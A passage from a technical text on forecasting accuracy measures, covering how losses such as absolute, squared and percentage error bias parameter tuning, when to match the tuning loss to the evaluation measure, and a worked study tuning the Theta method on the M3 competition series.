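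The best candidate depends on how much harm the errors do. A is best if every missing or surplus unit does the same harm. B may be better if large errors do disproportionate harm, for example by forcing a factory to stop. C makes sense if the low period matters as much as the others and an 80% error there is worse than a 40% error elsewhere.

The margins differ too. A beats C by only two units of absolute error, and would have lost to C if its last forecast had been 67 instead of 70. C's lead on sAPE is much larger, since its total is about a third of either rival's.

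### Choices that cannot change the result

Some choices of loss make no difference to tuning. Gneiting points out that multiplying a loss by a positive constant, or adding a term that depends only on the actual value, leaves the best forecast unchanged. The same holds when candidates are compared on a fixed set of errors, so the best candidate is the same whether the losses are totalled or averaged, and whether sAPE is expressed as a percentage or a fraction.

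MSE and RMSE also choose the same candidate, because taking the square root does not change the order. In the example the RMSEs are 15.5, 11 and 20, so B still has the lowest error. But this holds only if the forecaster pools the squared errors across origins before taking the root. Suppose one candidate has an MSE of 0 at the first origin and 64 at the second, while another has 25 at both. The second candidate has the lower total, 50 against 64. If the forecaster instead takes the root at each origin and then averages, the first candidate has the lower average, 4 against 5.

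On a single series, the candidate with the lowest MAE also has the lowest MASE, as long as the scaling factor is fixed. It also has the lowest weighted MAPE, which divides the total absolute error by the total of the actual values over the same window, and the lowest ratio of MAE to that of a benchmark forecast for the same periods. *Error measures* warns that people often miscalculate MASE by taking the naive errors from the held-out data instead of the training data. With one origin, this mistake changes the reported figure but not the chosen parameter.

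With several origins, MAE and MASE can rank methods differently if the software recomputes the scaling factor at each one. In the shop's data, the average naive error over weeks 1 to 8 is 17/7, or 2.43. Sales then fell from 117 to 104, which raises the average over weeks 1 to 9 to 3.75. Dividing by these averages makes an absolute error in a forecast from week 8 count about one and a half times as much as the same error in a forecast from week 9.

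Suppose candidate P has an MAE of 4 from week 8 and 6 from week 9, and candidate Q has 6.5 and 3. Q has the lower average MAE, 4.75 against 5. But after dividing by the scaling factors, 2.43 for week 8 and 3.75 for week 9, P has the lower average MASE, 1.62 against 1.74. The forecaster can avoid this reversal by computing the scaling factor once, from the data before the first origin, and using it throughout.

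Scaling factors are least reliable when there is little training data. For seasonal series, the naive forecast is often the value from the same season a year earlier, so two years of monthly data give only 12 differences to average. In *Foundation or Formula?*, Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory (2026) simulated one such monthly process and found that the factor's standard deviation was 33% of its mean with 24 observations and 9% with 200. For a second seasonal process, it was between 34% and 44% of the mean at every length they tried. They treat absolute levels of MASE in those cases as imprecise, but ratios between methods on the same series as much less affected. The noise does matter when a forecaster tunes one parameter across many series, because it changes how much weight each series gets.

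### Outliers and values near zero

Squared error gives large misses extra weight. *Error measures* compares two forecasts of a series that alternates between 10 and 12 for ten months. The first is always 11, while the second alternates between 9.5 and 11.5, so it is always half a unit too low. The second has a lower mean absolute error (0.5 against 1) and a lower mean squared error (0.25 against 1).

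The chapter then changes one actual value from 10 to 20. The MAEs become 1.8 for the flat forecast and 1.5 for the alternating one, so the alternating forecast still wins. But the MSEs become 9 and 11.25, so the flat forecast now wins on that measure. The flat forecast missed the changed month by 9 and the alternating one by 10.5. After squaring, that difference outweighs the alternating forecast's smaller errors in the other nine months.

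Whether squared error's sensitivity to outliers is a fault depends on the outlier. Tuning should not depend on a data-entry mistake or a one-off bulk order. But if extreme months recur and are expensive, a loss that downplays them is the wrong one. Before accepting the chosen parameter, forecasters who use squared error should check whether a few observations account for most of the total error and, if so, find out what caused them.

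With percentage errors, by contrast, an unusually low month can dominate the choice of parameter, while an unusually high one hardly affects it. If the forecast is 100 and the actual value is 10, the APE is 900%. If the actual value is 1,000, the APE is only 90%, and doubling the forecast reduces it only to 80%.

APE can't be used when the actual value is zero. *Error measures* criticizes software that leaves such periods out, because doing so ignores the difference between forecasts of 100 and 1,000 for a month without sales. sAPE can be calculated for that month, but it is 200% for every positive forecast, so it doesn't distinguish between them either. It is also 200% whenever the actual value and the forecast have opposite signs, as they may with profits or growth rates, regardless of the size of the error.

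Some older definitions of sMAPE leave out the absolute values in the divisor, so the result can be negative, as *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* observed on real data. R-bloggers' *Errors on percentage errors* points out that one such version has no upper or lower limit, although its proponents gave its range as −200 to 200. The definitions differ only by constant factors on positive data, but anyone reusing code on data with negative values should check which definition it uses.

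Some variants of APE accept zeros. In *Hierarchical Dynamic Modeling for Individualized Bayesian Forecasting*, Yanchenko, Deng and colleagues (2021) forecast how much individual households would buy at a supermarket, where most weekly figures are zero. Their loss is APE when the actual value is positive and ŷ/(1+ŷ) when it is zero. This avoids division by zero but strengthens the bias toward low forecasts. The best forecast under this loss is never higher than the best forecast under APE, which is never above the median.

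### Over- and under-forecasts

APE and sAPE are each symmetric in one sense and asymmetric in another, although people often call APE asymmetric and sAPE symmetric. APE penalizes misses of the same number of units equally, so if the actual value is 10, forecasts of 9 and 11 both have an APE of 10%. But a forecast of half the actual value has an APE of 50%, while a forecast of twice the actual value has an APE of 100%, even though both are off by the same factor. For positive data, the APE of an under-forecast can't exceed 100%, while the APE of an over-forecast has no limit, which makes low forecasts safer.

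sAPE gives equal penalties to forecasts that are wrong by the same ratio. If the actual value is 10, forecasts of 5 and 20 both get a penalty of 67%. But forecasts of 9 and 11, which are both off by 1, get penalties of 10.5% and 9.5%. Goodwin and Lawton (1999) pointed out this unequal treatment of positive and negative errors in *On the asymmetry of the symmetric mean absolute percentage error*, and Hewamalage and colleagues consider sMAPE "arguably even less symmetric" than MAPE.

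sAPE penalizes a forecast that is too low more than one that is too high by the same amount, and the difference grows with the size of the miss. If the actual value is 100, a forecast of 50 has an sAPE of 67%, while a forecast of 150 has an sAPE of 40%. Tuning a trend parameter on sAPE may therefore produce a steeper trend than tuning it on absolute error, particularly if the validation window contains large misses in both directions.

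Dividing the error by the forecast instead of the actual value pushes forecasts upwards. The best forecast is then the median of the density reweighted by y, which is about 128 in the lognormal example, well above the mean. *Percentage and Relative Error Measures in Forecast Evaluation* finds that two large families of scale-free measures can create incentives for pessimism or optimism, depending on the measure.

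The bias of APE matters in practice because the measure is common. Gneiting cites three surveys of businesses and organizations, published between 1995 and 2007, in which 44% to 52% of respondents used it. A company that sets stock levels from forecasts tuned by APE may regularly run short while its reported accuracy improves.

### The log accuracy ratio

Tofallis, in *A better measure of relative prediction accuracy for model selection*, proposes an alternative for people who care about relative errors but want to avoid the downward bias. The log accuracy ratio is

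$$Q = \ln\!\left(\frac{\hat y}{y}\right)$$

and the forecaster minimises the sum of Q² or of |Q|. A forecast of half the actual value and a forecast of twice the actual value give the same penalty. For small errors, Q is close to the ordinary percentage error: a forecast 5% too high has a Q of 0.049.

Since Q is the difference between two logarithms, the results for squared and absolute error carry over to the log scale. The best forecast is the median of Y under |Q| and the geometric mean (the exponential of the average logarithm) under Q². Tofallis proves the corresponding result for regression models and considers it an advantage over MAPE, because models fitted by minimizing MAPE do not predict a simple statistic. In the lognormal example, the best forecast is 100 under both |Q| and Q², compared with 78 under APE.

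Tofallis also reports simulations in which the log ratio was far better than MAPE for choosing between models. The random error in those simulations multiplied the true value, so the scatter grew with the level of the series. A log scale is most natural for errors of that kind, so the results are weaker evidence about series whose errors stay the same size as the level changes.

The log ratio requires actual values and forecasts to be positive, which rules out months without sales. Adding one to every value before taking logarithms avoids the problem, but the chosen parameter may then depend on whether the data are in units or in thousands. The log ratio is also sensitive to very low values. If the forecast is 100, an actual value of 1 gives a Q² of 21, while an actual value of 200 gives 0.48, so one month with almost no sales can outweigh dozens of ordinary months. Using |Q| reduces this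 sensitivity but does not remove it.

The log ratio does not reward forecasting the mean either. A shop that stocked 100 units every month in the lognormal example would be about 12% short of average demand. Someone who needs correct totals should use squared error or convert the forecast to a mean. Because the log ratio measures proportions, it penalizes a forecast of 2 for an actual value of 1 as much as a forecast of 2,000 for an actual value of 1,000. In the tuning example, the totals of |Q| are 0.94, 1.06 and 0.34, so the log ratio selects C, as sAPE does, which is still the wrong choice if the cost of an error depends on the number of units.

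## Whether to tune with the measure you will be judged by

Each loss rewards a different kind of forecast, so tuning with the evaluation measure is right when there is plenty of data. When data is scarce, a different loss can work better, because some losses give a noisier choice of parameter than others, and that noise can do more harm than a slight mismatch between the tuning loss and the evaluation measure.

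### The case for matching

In *Prediction with a Generalized Cost of Error Function*, a reprint of a 1969 paper, Granger (2001) objected to routinely assuming squared-error costs. In economics and management, the cost of a large error is rarely proportional to its square, and over- and under-forecasts often cost different amounts. Granger proposed adding a constant to the usual forecast. Under fairly general conditions, this constant is zero when the cost function is symmetric.

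Weiss (1996), in *Estimating Time Series Models Using the Relevant Cost Function*, went further and used the forecaster's cost function both to select the model and to estimate its parameters. Dumitrescu and Hansen (2013), in *Parameter Estimation with Out-of-Sample Objective*, trace the general rule of estimating and evaluating by the same criterion back to Granger. They count Andersen and Weiss (1984), in *Estimating time series models using the relevant forecast evaluation criterion*, among its supporters.

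The rule rests on the law of large numbers. Let θ* be the parameter value with the smallest expected loss under the evaluation measure. If the series is stationary, the average loss at each parameter value approaches its expected loss as the sample grows, so the parameter value with the smallest average loss approaches θ*. Minimising a different loss tends towards the best value for that loss, which may not be θ*.

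But this argument only establishes where the estimate ends up with unlimited data. It doesn't establish how close the estimate is after 20 observations.

### Coherent and incoherent losses

Hansen and Dumitrescu (2020) study that gap in *How should parameter estimation be tailored to the objective?*, a later version of the 2013 draft. The *Journal of Econometrics* published the later version in 2022. They call two criteria coherent if the same parameter value is ideal under both, and incoherent otherwise. Squared and absolute error are coherent for estimating the centre of a symmetric distribution, where the mean equals the median. They are incoherent for the lognormal sales in the previous section, which have a median of 100 and a mean of 113.

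More data does not remove the disadvantage of incoherence. Fitting a constant forecast to those sales by squared error gives 113, which adds about 1.35 units to the expected error each month if the evaluation measure is absolute error. Hansen and Dumitrescu prove that when the sample has n observations and the evaluation covers n future periods, the total disadvantage grows in proportion to n. Here it comes to about 135 units over 100 months and 1,350 over 1,000.

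The total disadvantage grows without limit, but the monthly disadvantage stays at 1.35 units, or 3% of the expected absolute error. Using an incoherent loss may therefore be certain to give worse results in the long run and still do little harm.

### The expected cost of estimation

A coherent loss aims at the right value but still misses it in a finite sample. For someone who fits with the evaluation measure itself, the expected cost of missing is, in large samples,

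$$\tfrac12\,\mathrm{tr}(A^{-1}B)$$

This is the extra loss, compared with knowing θ*, added up over n future periods after fitting on n past ones. The symbols are:

- A is the curvature of the expected loss at θ*, meaning its second derivative with respect to the parameters. A high curvature means that the loss rises steeply as the parameter moves away from θ*.
- B is the long-run variance of the slope (first derivative) of the loss at θ*. It measures how strongly individual observations pull the estimate up or down, and includes the effect of correlation between periods.
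- tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With one parameter, A and B are ordinary numbers and the cost is B/(2A).

With one parameter, the estimate has a variance of about B/(nA²), because noisier slopes make it vary more and higher curvature makes it vary less. Near θ*, an estimation error of d adds ½Ad² to the expected loss in each future period. Multiplying ½A by the variance, and then by n periods, gives a total added loss of B/(2A). For the mean under squared error, A is 2 and B is 4σ², where σ² is the variance of the data, so the total is σ².

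If the forecaster fits with a different coherent loss, only the variance of the estimate changes. The ½A stays the same because the evaluation measure has not changed. So the best coherent loss for fitting is the one that gives the least variable estimate, whether or not it matches the evaluation measure.

Maximum likelihood chooses the parameters under which the observed data would have been most probable. In large samples, it normally gives the estimates with the lowest variance, because it reaches the Cramér–Rao bound, a lower limit on variance, when the assumed distribution is correct. Hansen and Dumitrescu use this to prove that a correctly specified likelihood does at least as well as estimating the parameters with the evaluation measure itself, for any measure that meets their conditions.

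### The mean and the median

The simplest example is estimating the centre of a symmetric distribution from n independent values. Minimising squared error gives the sample mean, which has variance σ²/n. Minimising absolute error gives the sample median. In that case B is 1 and A is 2f, where f is the probability density at the centre, so the median's variance is about 1/(4nf²).

For normal data, f is 1/(σ√(2π)), which makes the variance of the median πσ²/(2n), about 1.57 times that of the mean. Fitting by squared error therefore gives better forecasts even when the evaluation measure is absolute error. With a standard deviation of 10 and 25 observations, the expected absolute error is about 8.14 after fitting by squared error and 8.23 after fitting by absolute error. This difference is only about 1%, much smaller than the difference in variance, because most of the forecast error comes from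 random variation in the future value.

The ranking reverses for the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and heavier tails. Its density falls off as $e^{-|y-m|/b}$ on either side of the centre m, where b sets the spread. A single value has variance 2b², so the mean of n values has variance 2b²/n, while the median's variance is about half that, b²/n. Fitting by absolute error is therefore better, even when the evaluation measure is squared error.

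In both cases the maximum likelihood estimate does better. This is the mean for normal data and the median for Laplace data. Real errors often fall between these two distributions. If 90% of values come from a normal distribution and 10% from another with the same centre and three times the standard deviation, the mean and the median have almost the same variance. With more outliers, the median is better.

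Skewed data add a bias to the comparison. Suppose sales are lognormal with a median of 100 and a σ (now the standard deviation of the logarithm) of 0.2, and forecasts are evaluated by absolute error. By the same large-sample approximations, fitting by absolute error adds about 12.5 units of absolute error in total over n future months. Fitting by squared error adds about 8.3 + 0.08n, where the second term comes from forecasting the mean, 102, instead of the median.

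The mismatched loss therefore performs better up to about 50 observations. With a σ of 0.1 it performs better up to about 220, but with a σ of 0.5 only up to about five. How much data is needed before matching performs better depends heavily on how skewed the series is.

### When the model is wrong

Using a likelihood usually takes an extra step, because the forecast has to be calculated from the estimated parameters. For lognormal sales, the forecaster estimates the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the logarithms, and the best forecast under absolute percentage error is $e^{\mu-\sigma^2}$. With a σ of 0.5, estimation error adds about a quarter less to the expected loss this way than when the forecaster minimises the percentage error directly. But the formula is correct only for lognormal data. For another distribution it generally gives the wrong forecast however long the sample, which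 makes the likelihood an incoherent criterion.

With one parameter, the cost of the likelihood route is then approximately

$$\tfrac12 A\,\big(n\,\mathrm{Var}(\tilde\theta) + n\,\mathrm{bias}^2\big)$$

where $\tilde\theta$ is the likelihood-based estimate. As n grows, the first term settles at a fixed value and the second keeps growing if the bias is fixed. So a slightly wrong model can still beat direct matching on a short series, but will lose to it on a long one.

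Hansen and Dumitrescu measured the trade-off with LinEx loss, which rises roughly exponentially for errors in one direction and roughly linearly in the other. They simulated samples of 200 and fitted them either by minimizing LinEx loss or by maximizing a normal likelihood and applying the appropriate formula. With moderate asymmetry and normal data, the likelihood method's loss from estimation was 11% lower than that of LinEx fitting. At three increasing departures from normality, it was 8% higher, 45% higher and more than twice as high. A standard normality test detected these departures in 19%, 48% and 81% of samples, so a forecaster could easily miss a harmful one.

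These percentages apply only to the loss added by estimating the parameter. In the normal case, the two added losses were 0.85 and 0.75 over 200 periods, when even a perfect choice of parameter would leave a total loss of about 100. Stronger asymmetry halved the likelihood's relative added loss on normal data, but at the largest of those three departures the likelihood added six times as much loss as direct matching.

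Forecasting several steps ahead raises the same issue. An iterated forecast comes from a model fitted one step ahead, usually by likelihood, and then applied repeatedly to its own forecasts. A direct forecast comes from a model fitted at the required horizon with the evaluation loss. In the 2013 draft, Dumitrescu and Hansen found that iterated forecasts did better when the model, a first-order autoregression, was correct. This advantage grew with the horizon, except when the series was close to a random walk.

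On real data, the result depended on the model. Hansen and Dumitrescu forecast average stock volatility up to 22 trading days ahead, fitting on 2005 to 2012 and evaluating on 2013 to 2017. With two simple autoregressions, direct forecasts were almost always better. With a richer model that includes weekly and monthly averages, the harm from the model's imperfections depended on the loss. Direct forecasts gained ground as the horizon lengthened, but under the most asymmetric loss, iterated forecasts were significantly better at every horizon beyond one day.

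Research on business decisions reached a similar conclusion. Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2023), in *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation*, compared fitting a distribution by likelihood with choosing its parameters to minimise the cost of the resulting decisions. One application is deciding how much stock to order when surplus and missing units have different costs. If the costs are equal, the loss is proportional to absolute error. With a correct model and enough data, the likelihood approach was better across the whole distribution of outcomes, not only on average. With a wrong model, the ranking of the two approaches reversed.

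Every model is at least slightly wrong, so taken literally, that result would make the likelihood approach useless. *Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization* (Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues, 2025) removed this abrupt switch by deriving results for finite samples. The likelihood approach is still better at avoiding very large losses when the model is nearly right, and minimising the decision cost is better when the model is clearly wrong.

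### From fitting to tuning

These theorems are about fitting a continuous parameter to a sample, usually with a smooth loss. Tuning compares a few candidate values on a validation window, so the formula for the loss due to estimation does not apply directly, but the distinction between bias and noise still applies.

With a small set of candidates, two losses are coherent if the same candidate has the lowest expected loss under both. This can hold even if the ideal values under the two losses differ slightly, because the same grid point may be best under both. If the best candidates differ, a longer window makes tuning with the mismatched loss more likely to select the wrong one, but the harm per period can't exceed the difference between the best and worst candidates.

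Noise works as it does for the mean and the median. Suppose sales vary around a constant level. One candidate forecasts that level exactly, and another is always half a standard deviation too high, so the first is better under both squared and absolute error. With 20 independent validation errors, the approximate chances of choosing the better candidate are:

| Distribution of sales | Tuning by squared error | Tuning by absolute error |
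|---|---|---|
| Normal | 87% | 83% |
| Laplace | 87% | 92% |

For candidates that are closer together, absolute error again needs about 1.57 times as many validation errors as squared error to be equally reliable on normal data, and half as many on Laplace data. The choice still has little effect on accuracy. In this example, if the data are normal and the evaluation measure is absolute error, tuning with absolute error instead of squared error raises the expected error by about half a per cent.

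When the window is short, it is therefore better to tune with the less noisy loss, provided the two losses are at least roughly coherent. The less noisy loss is squared error when the validation errors look normal and absolute error when a few are very large. For positive data whose scatter grows with the level, squared errors of the logarithms may be less noisy than either. When relative errors are modest, absolute error and log errors are also roughly coherent with sMAPE, so either can be used for tuning in its place.

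Forecasters can easily overestimate how long their window is. The rolling-origin set-up with 171 errors covers only 18 held-out months, so many of its errors share a month. Unlike a simple count of errors, the long-run variance in B accounts for this kind of dependence.

The case for tuning with the loss you will be judged by is stronger when the window is long, the data are skewed or the model is wrong. Skew matters less when no candidate can move the forecasts away from the mean, as with SES on a series with a constant level. A wrong model can make losses incoherent even when the random errors are symmetric. For example, when SES is used on a series with an irregular trend, every value of α leaves systematic errors, and squared and absolute error may weigh these differently.

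The forecaster can test for this with little extra computation by calculating both losses from the same stored forecasts. Hansen and Dumitrescu suggest a similar check for fitting, in which the likelihood-based estimate is compared with the one that minimises the evaluation loss. If both losses select the same candidate or neighbouring ones, the choice of loss hardly matters. A disagreement in a short window may be only noise, but one that persists across many origins suggests incoherence, and then the evaluation measure is the safer choice. Persistent disagreement may also be a reason to improve the model. Hansen and Dumitrescu cite work by Frank Schorfheide on autoregressions in which switching to the evaluation loss and enlarging the model were substitutes for each other.

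## A complete worked case: tuning the Theta method

Fioruci and colleagues devised their loss formula and eight window set-ups to tune the Theta method. In the same 2015 study, they tried every set-up with three tuning losses on 3,003 series and recorded accuracy and run time. Readers can therefore compare how the loss, the window and the extra computing each affected accuracy on the same data.

### The Theta method

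Assimakopoulos and Nikolopoulos introduced the Theta method in 2000, and it had the best results in the M3-Competition. It is still a common benchmark. In the later M4-Competition it did well but lost to more elaborate hybrid methods, according to *Probabilistic forecasting via post-processing prediction errors* (2026).

The forecaster first fits a straight line, a + bt, to the series by least squares. The next step is to create an artificial series, called a theta line, by multiplying every deviation from the straight line by a number θ:

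$$Z_t(\theta) = (a+bt) + \theta\,\big[y_t-(a+bt)\big]$$

The theta line is the straight line when θ = 0 and the original data when θ = 1. When θ = 2, every bump and dip is twice as large as in the original data. The forecaster extends the straight line into the future, forecasts the theta line with SES, and takes a weighted average of the two forecasts.

The weights follow from one requirement, which is that the same weighted average of the two lines over the past should give back the original data. The theta line deviates from the straight line θ times as much as the data do, so its weight has to be 1/θ. That leaves 1 − 1/θ for the straight line. The forecast for k periods after the last observation, n, is then

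$$\hat y_{n+k|n} = \Big(1-\frac1\theta\Big)\big[a+b(n+k)\big] + \frac1\theta\,\hat Z_{n+k|n}(\theta)$$

where $\hat Z_{n+k|n}(\theta)$ is the SES forecast of the theta line. If θ = 1, the straight line has no weight and the theta line is the data, so the method is plain SES. If θ = 2, both weights are one half, and this is the classic Theta method.

Suppose yearly sales were 100, 104, 103, 107 and 111. The least-squares line is 97.5 + 2.5t, which reaches 112.5 in year 6. With θ = 2, the theta line is 100, 105.5, 101, 106.5 and 112. If α is 0.5 and the starting level is 100, the SES forecast for the theta line is 108.1. Averaging this with 112.5 gives 110.3. The same steps for other years and other values of θ, keeping α at 0.5, give:

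| θ | Weight of the straight line | Year 6 | Year 7 | Year 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (SES) | 0% | 107.9 | 107.9 | 107.9 |
| 2 (classic) | 50% | 110.3 | 111.5 | 112.8 |
| 5 | 80% | 111.8 | 113.8 | 115.8 |

Because the SES part is flat, all the growth in the forecast comes from the straight line. The forecast rises each year by a share 1 − 1/θ of the fitted slope, so tuning θ mostly means deciding how much of the past trend to continue. θ also makes up for the tendency of SES to lag behind a trend. For a long series and a fixed α, the Theta forecast is approximately

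$$\text{SES forecast} + \Big(1-\frac1\theta\Big)\,b\,\Big(k+\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\Big)$$

where (1−α)/α is the number of periods by which SES trails a steady trend. Hyndman and Billah (2001), in *Unmasking the Theta method*, showed that the classic method is equivalent to SES with a constant drift. That drift is half the slope of the straight line.

The software tests for seasonality by checking whether values one year apart are significantly correlated. If they are, it divides the series by seasonal factors before fitting anything and multiplies the forecasts by the same factors afterwards.

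### The M3 series and the design

The M3 series are mostly business and economic data. The International Institute of Forecasters, which distributes them, lists 828 microeconomic, 731 macroeconomic, 519 industry, 413 demographic and 308 financial series, and 204 others. The minimum lengths below are from the University of Nicosia's *M3 competition* page.

| Frequency | Number of series | Minimum length | Horizon | Share of all forecasts |
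|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 645 | 14 | 6 | 10% |
| Quarterly | 756 | 16 | 8 | 16% |
| Monthly | 1,428 | 48 | 18 | 69% |
| Other | 174 | 60 | 8 | 4% |

Multiplying the number of series by the horizon gives 37,014 forecasts, an average of 12.3 per series. The study's overall scores weight every forecast equally, so they depend mostly on the monthly series, even though fewer than half of the series are monthly.

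The candidate values for θ ran from 1 to 5 in steps of 0.5. Fioruci and colleagues stopped at 5 because a large θ makes the theta line too erratic to forecast. They used a coarse grid because a small change in θ hardly alters the line, and because the numerical optimiser they considered was slow. Steps at the low end of the grid change the trend's share of the forecast the most. Moving from 1 to 1.5 raises it from 0% to 33%, while moving from 4.5 to 5 raises it only from 78% to 80%. If the nine candidates were spaced evenly by trend share instead, six would be at or below θ = 2.

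Combining three tuning losses (sAPE, AE and SE) with eight window set-ups gave 24 tuned versions of the method. The evaluation measures on the test period were sMAPE and MASE.

For a monthly series under set-up (c), the software adjusts the series for seasonality and places origins 18, 12 and 6 months before the end of the history. At each origin, it fits the method with each of the nine candidates and forecasts the remaining months. This gives 18 + 12 + 6 = 36 errors per candidate. Tuning takes 27 fits, and the refit on the whole history for the final forecast brings the total to 28.

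Changing the tuning loss affects only the choice of θ, not the way SES estimates α and the starting level.

### Overall accuracy and run time

The next table gives the results for the versions tuned with sAPE. The number of fits is nine times the average number of origins, plus one for the final forecast.

| Version | Fits per series, about | Overall sMAPE (%) | Minutes for all 3,003 series |
|---|---|---|---|
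| Classic (θ = 2) | 1 | 13.09 | 0.20 |
| (a) fixed origin | 10 | 12.96 | 1.44 |
| (b) | 19 | 12.90 | 2.66 |
| (c) | 28 | 12.88 | 4.26 |
| (d) rolling origin | 112 | 12.85 | 15.99 |
| (e) non-overlapping blocks | 19 | 12.95 | 2.63 |
| (f) | 37 | 12.93 | 5.01 |
| (g) | 55 | 12.95 | 8.05 |
| (h) rolling origin, earlier start | 112 | 13.07 | 15.22 |

All eight versions had lower errors than the classic method, but the largest improvement, from (d), was only 0.24 percentage points, or 1.8% of the classic method's error. For a product that sells about 1,000 units a month, that would reduce a typical miss from about 131 units to about 128.

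Other parts of the method matter more than the choice of θ. *Models for optimising the theta method* (Fiorucci, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2016), a journal article by largely the same team, reports results for SES on the M3 series with and without seasonal adjustment. SES had an sMAPE of 15.07 on the original data and 13.53 on the adjusted data, and the classic Theta method scored 13.05. So seasonal adjustment reduced the error by 1.54 points, and adding half the trend reduced it by another 0.48. Someone who inherits an untuned system would do better to check its seasonal adjustment before searching for the best θ.

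The gain per extra minute falls quickly as the window set-up becomes more elaborate:

| Change | Fall in sMAPE | Extra minutes | Fall per extra minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classic to (a) | 0.13 | 1.24 | 0.105 |
| (a) to (b) | 0.06 | 1.22 | 0.049 |
| (b) to (c) | 0.02 | 1.60 | 0.013 |
| (c) to (d) | 0.03 | 11.73 | 0.003 |

The last two falls are uncertain because the published scores have only two decimals. A fall of 0.02 could be anything from 0.01 to 0.03 before rounding. Even so, each extra minute spent going from the classic method to (a) lowered the score at least 25 times as much as each extra minute spent going from (c) to (d). Set-up (h) took almost as long as (d) and was less accurate than (a), which took a tenth of the time.

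The run times are consistent with the number of fits. The average horizon is 12.3, so (d) uses an average of 12.3 origins for each candidate, while (a) uses one. Including the final fit, (d) needs about 112 fits per series and (a) needs 10, a ratio of 11.2. The measured ratio of their run times was 11.1. Fitting every series once took an average of 0.135 to 0.152 minutes, depending on the tuned version, so a forecaster who has timed one set-up can predict the run times of the others fairly well.

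The absolute times are less informative. In the 2016 article, the classic method took 7.37 minutes on a laptop, 37 times as long as in 2015. Naive forecasts, SES and two automatic methods took only about three to four times as long, so most of the difference for Theta must come from the code, not the hardware. Within the 2015 study, tuning with SE took about a fifth less time than tuning with sAPE under both (a) and (d). This is unexplained, since the fits are the same and computing either loss takes almost no time.

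On the same computer, the automatic exponential smoothing routine in R's *forecast* package took 13.10 minutes and scored 13.57. Its automatic ARIMA routine, which predicts from past values and past errors, took 5.74 minutes and scored 14.30. Set-up (c) was faster and more accurate than both, while set-up (d) was more accurate but slower.

### The loss and the window compared

Changing the tuning loss had little effect. Across all set-ups, it moved the overall sMAPE by at most 0.09 and the overall MASE by at most 0.01. These are the overall sMAPE scores for four of the set-ups:

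| Set-up | Tuned with sAPE | Tuned with AE | Tuned with SE |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | 12.96 | 12.99 | 13.02 |
| (c) | 12.88 | 12.92 | 12.89 |
| (d) | 12.85 | 12.86 | 12.85 |
| (e) | 12.95 | 12.97 | 13.04 |

Matching the tuning loss to the evaluation measure improved sMAPE slightly. Averaged over set-ups (a) to (g), sMAPE was 12.92 when tuning with sAPE, 12.95 with AE and 12.97 with SE. Matching did not improve MASE, for which AE is the matching loss. Tuning with sAPE gave the same overall MASE as tuning with AE in six set-ups and a slightly better one in the other two, (g) and (h).

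Changing the window had a larger effect than changing the loss. With sAPE as the tuning loss, the overall sMAPE ranged from 12.85 to 13.07 across the eight set-ups, a spread of 0.22. The overall MASE ranged from 2.09 to 2.20, a spread of 0.11, which is about ten times the largest effect of changing the loss. But without set-up (h), the sMAPE spread falls to 0.11, only a little more than the 0.09 from changing the loss. The MASE spread falls to 0.08, still much larger than the 0.01 from changing the loss.

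The study's design limits how much the choice of loss could matter. All nine candidates use the same seasonal factors and the same straight line. They differ only in θ, which sets how far the theta line exaggerates deviations from the straight line and how much weight the theta line gets. The best version improved on a fixed θ of 2 by only 0.24 points, so two losses that both lead to reasonable choices of θ can't differ by much in accuracy. The average sAPE of about 13% suggests that most relative errors were modest. When relative errors are modest and the level of a series changes little within the validation window, sAPE is nearly proportional to AE, so the two losses tend to lead to the same θ.

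Averages over 37,014 forecasts can also hide larger differences in individual series. If AE selects θ = 1.5 for a product and SE selects 3, the two forecasts may differ a lot, but each loss's choice will be better for some products and worse for others, so the differences in accuracy can cancel out in the average. The losses may therefore often have chosen different values of θ, even though none scored much better than the others overall.

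Set-up (h) probably did poorly because its origins stop too early. To limit the run time, Fioruci and colleagues allowed at most h origins for each series. Set-up (h) starts 2h periods before the end and moves one period at a time, so it reaches this limit before the last h observations. Every other set-up has at least one origin at n − h or later, so it compares the candidates after fitting them on more recent data. Set-ups (e), (f) and (g) start as early as (h) but continue further, and they scored 12.93 to 12.95. The study has no version of (h) that continues to the end of the history, so this explanation is untested.

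### Yearly, quarterly, monthly and other series

No single window set-up was best at every frequency. These are the sMAPE scores with sAPE as the tuning loss:

| Version | Yearly | Quarterly | Monthly | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classic | 16.73 | 9.30 | 13.88 | 4.92 |
| (a) | 16.42 | 9.21 | 13.78 | 4.63 |
| (c) | 16.28 | **9.14** | 13.70 | 4.65 |
| (d) | 16.21 | **9.14** | **13.66** | 4.66 |
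| (e) | 16.08 | 9.28 | 13.80 | **4.56** |
| (f) | **15.96** | 9.37 | 13.76 | 4.58 |
| (h) | 16.11 | 9.41 | 13.93 | 4.65 |

In relative terms, tuning helped most with the yearly and "other" series. For yearly series, (f) reduced the error by 4.6%. The best improvements for quarterly and monthly series were both under 2%.

Fioruci and colleagues concluded that starting at n − 2h seemed suitable only for the "other" series, but their sMAPE figures suggest that it also suited the yearly ones. With either sAPE or AE, all four set-ups that start at n − 2h had lower yearly errors than all four that start at n − h. A yearly series under (a) has only six validation errors, so more of them may be especially useful. However, the yearly MASE was between 2.64 and 2.68 for every set-up, so the advantage is not well established.

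For quarterly series, by contrast, set-ups (f), (g) and (h) had higher errors than the classic method, which leaves θ at 2. Fitting on very little data may be one reason. Starting at n − 2h means going back 16 quarters, which is the whole history of the shortest quarterly series, so some first fits used only four observations. For monthly series, only (h) was worse than the classic method. Its first fit could have as few as 12 months of data, since the shortest monthly series had 48 and the first origin is 36 months before the end.

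For the "other" series, two exponential smoothing benchmarks beat every tuned version of Theta. The best tuned version, which used AE as the tuning loss, scored 4.54, compared with 4.26 for exponential smoothing with a trend that gradually flattens and 4.28 for automatic exponential smoothing. Both benchmarks also beat Theta on MASE, so the gap probably isn't an artefact of the percentage measure. Fioruci and colleagues also tried forecasting the theta line with the flattening-trend method instead of SES. This generally improved forecasts for the "other" series but took much longer. A version with a trend that does not flatten was always worse than SES.

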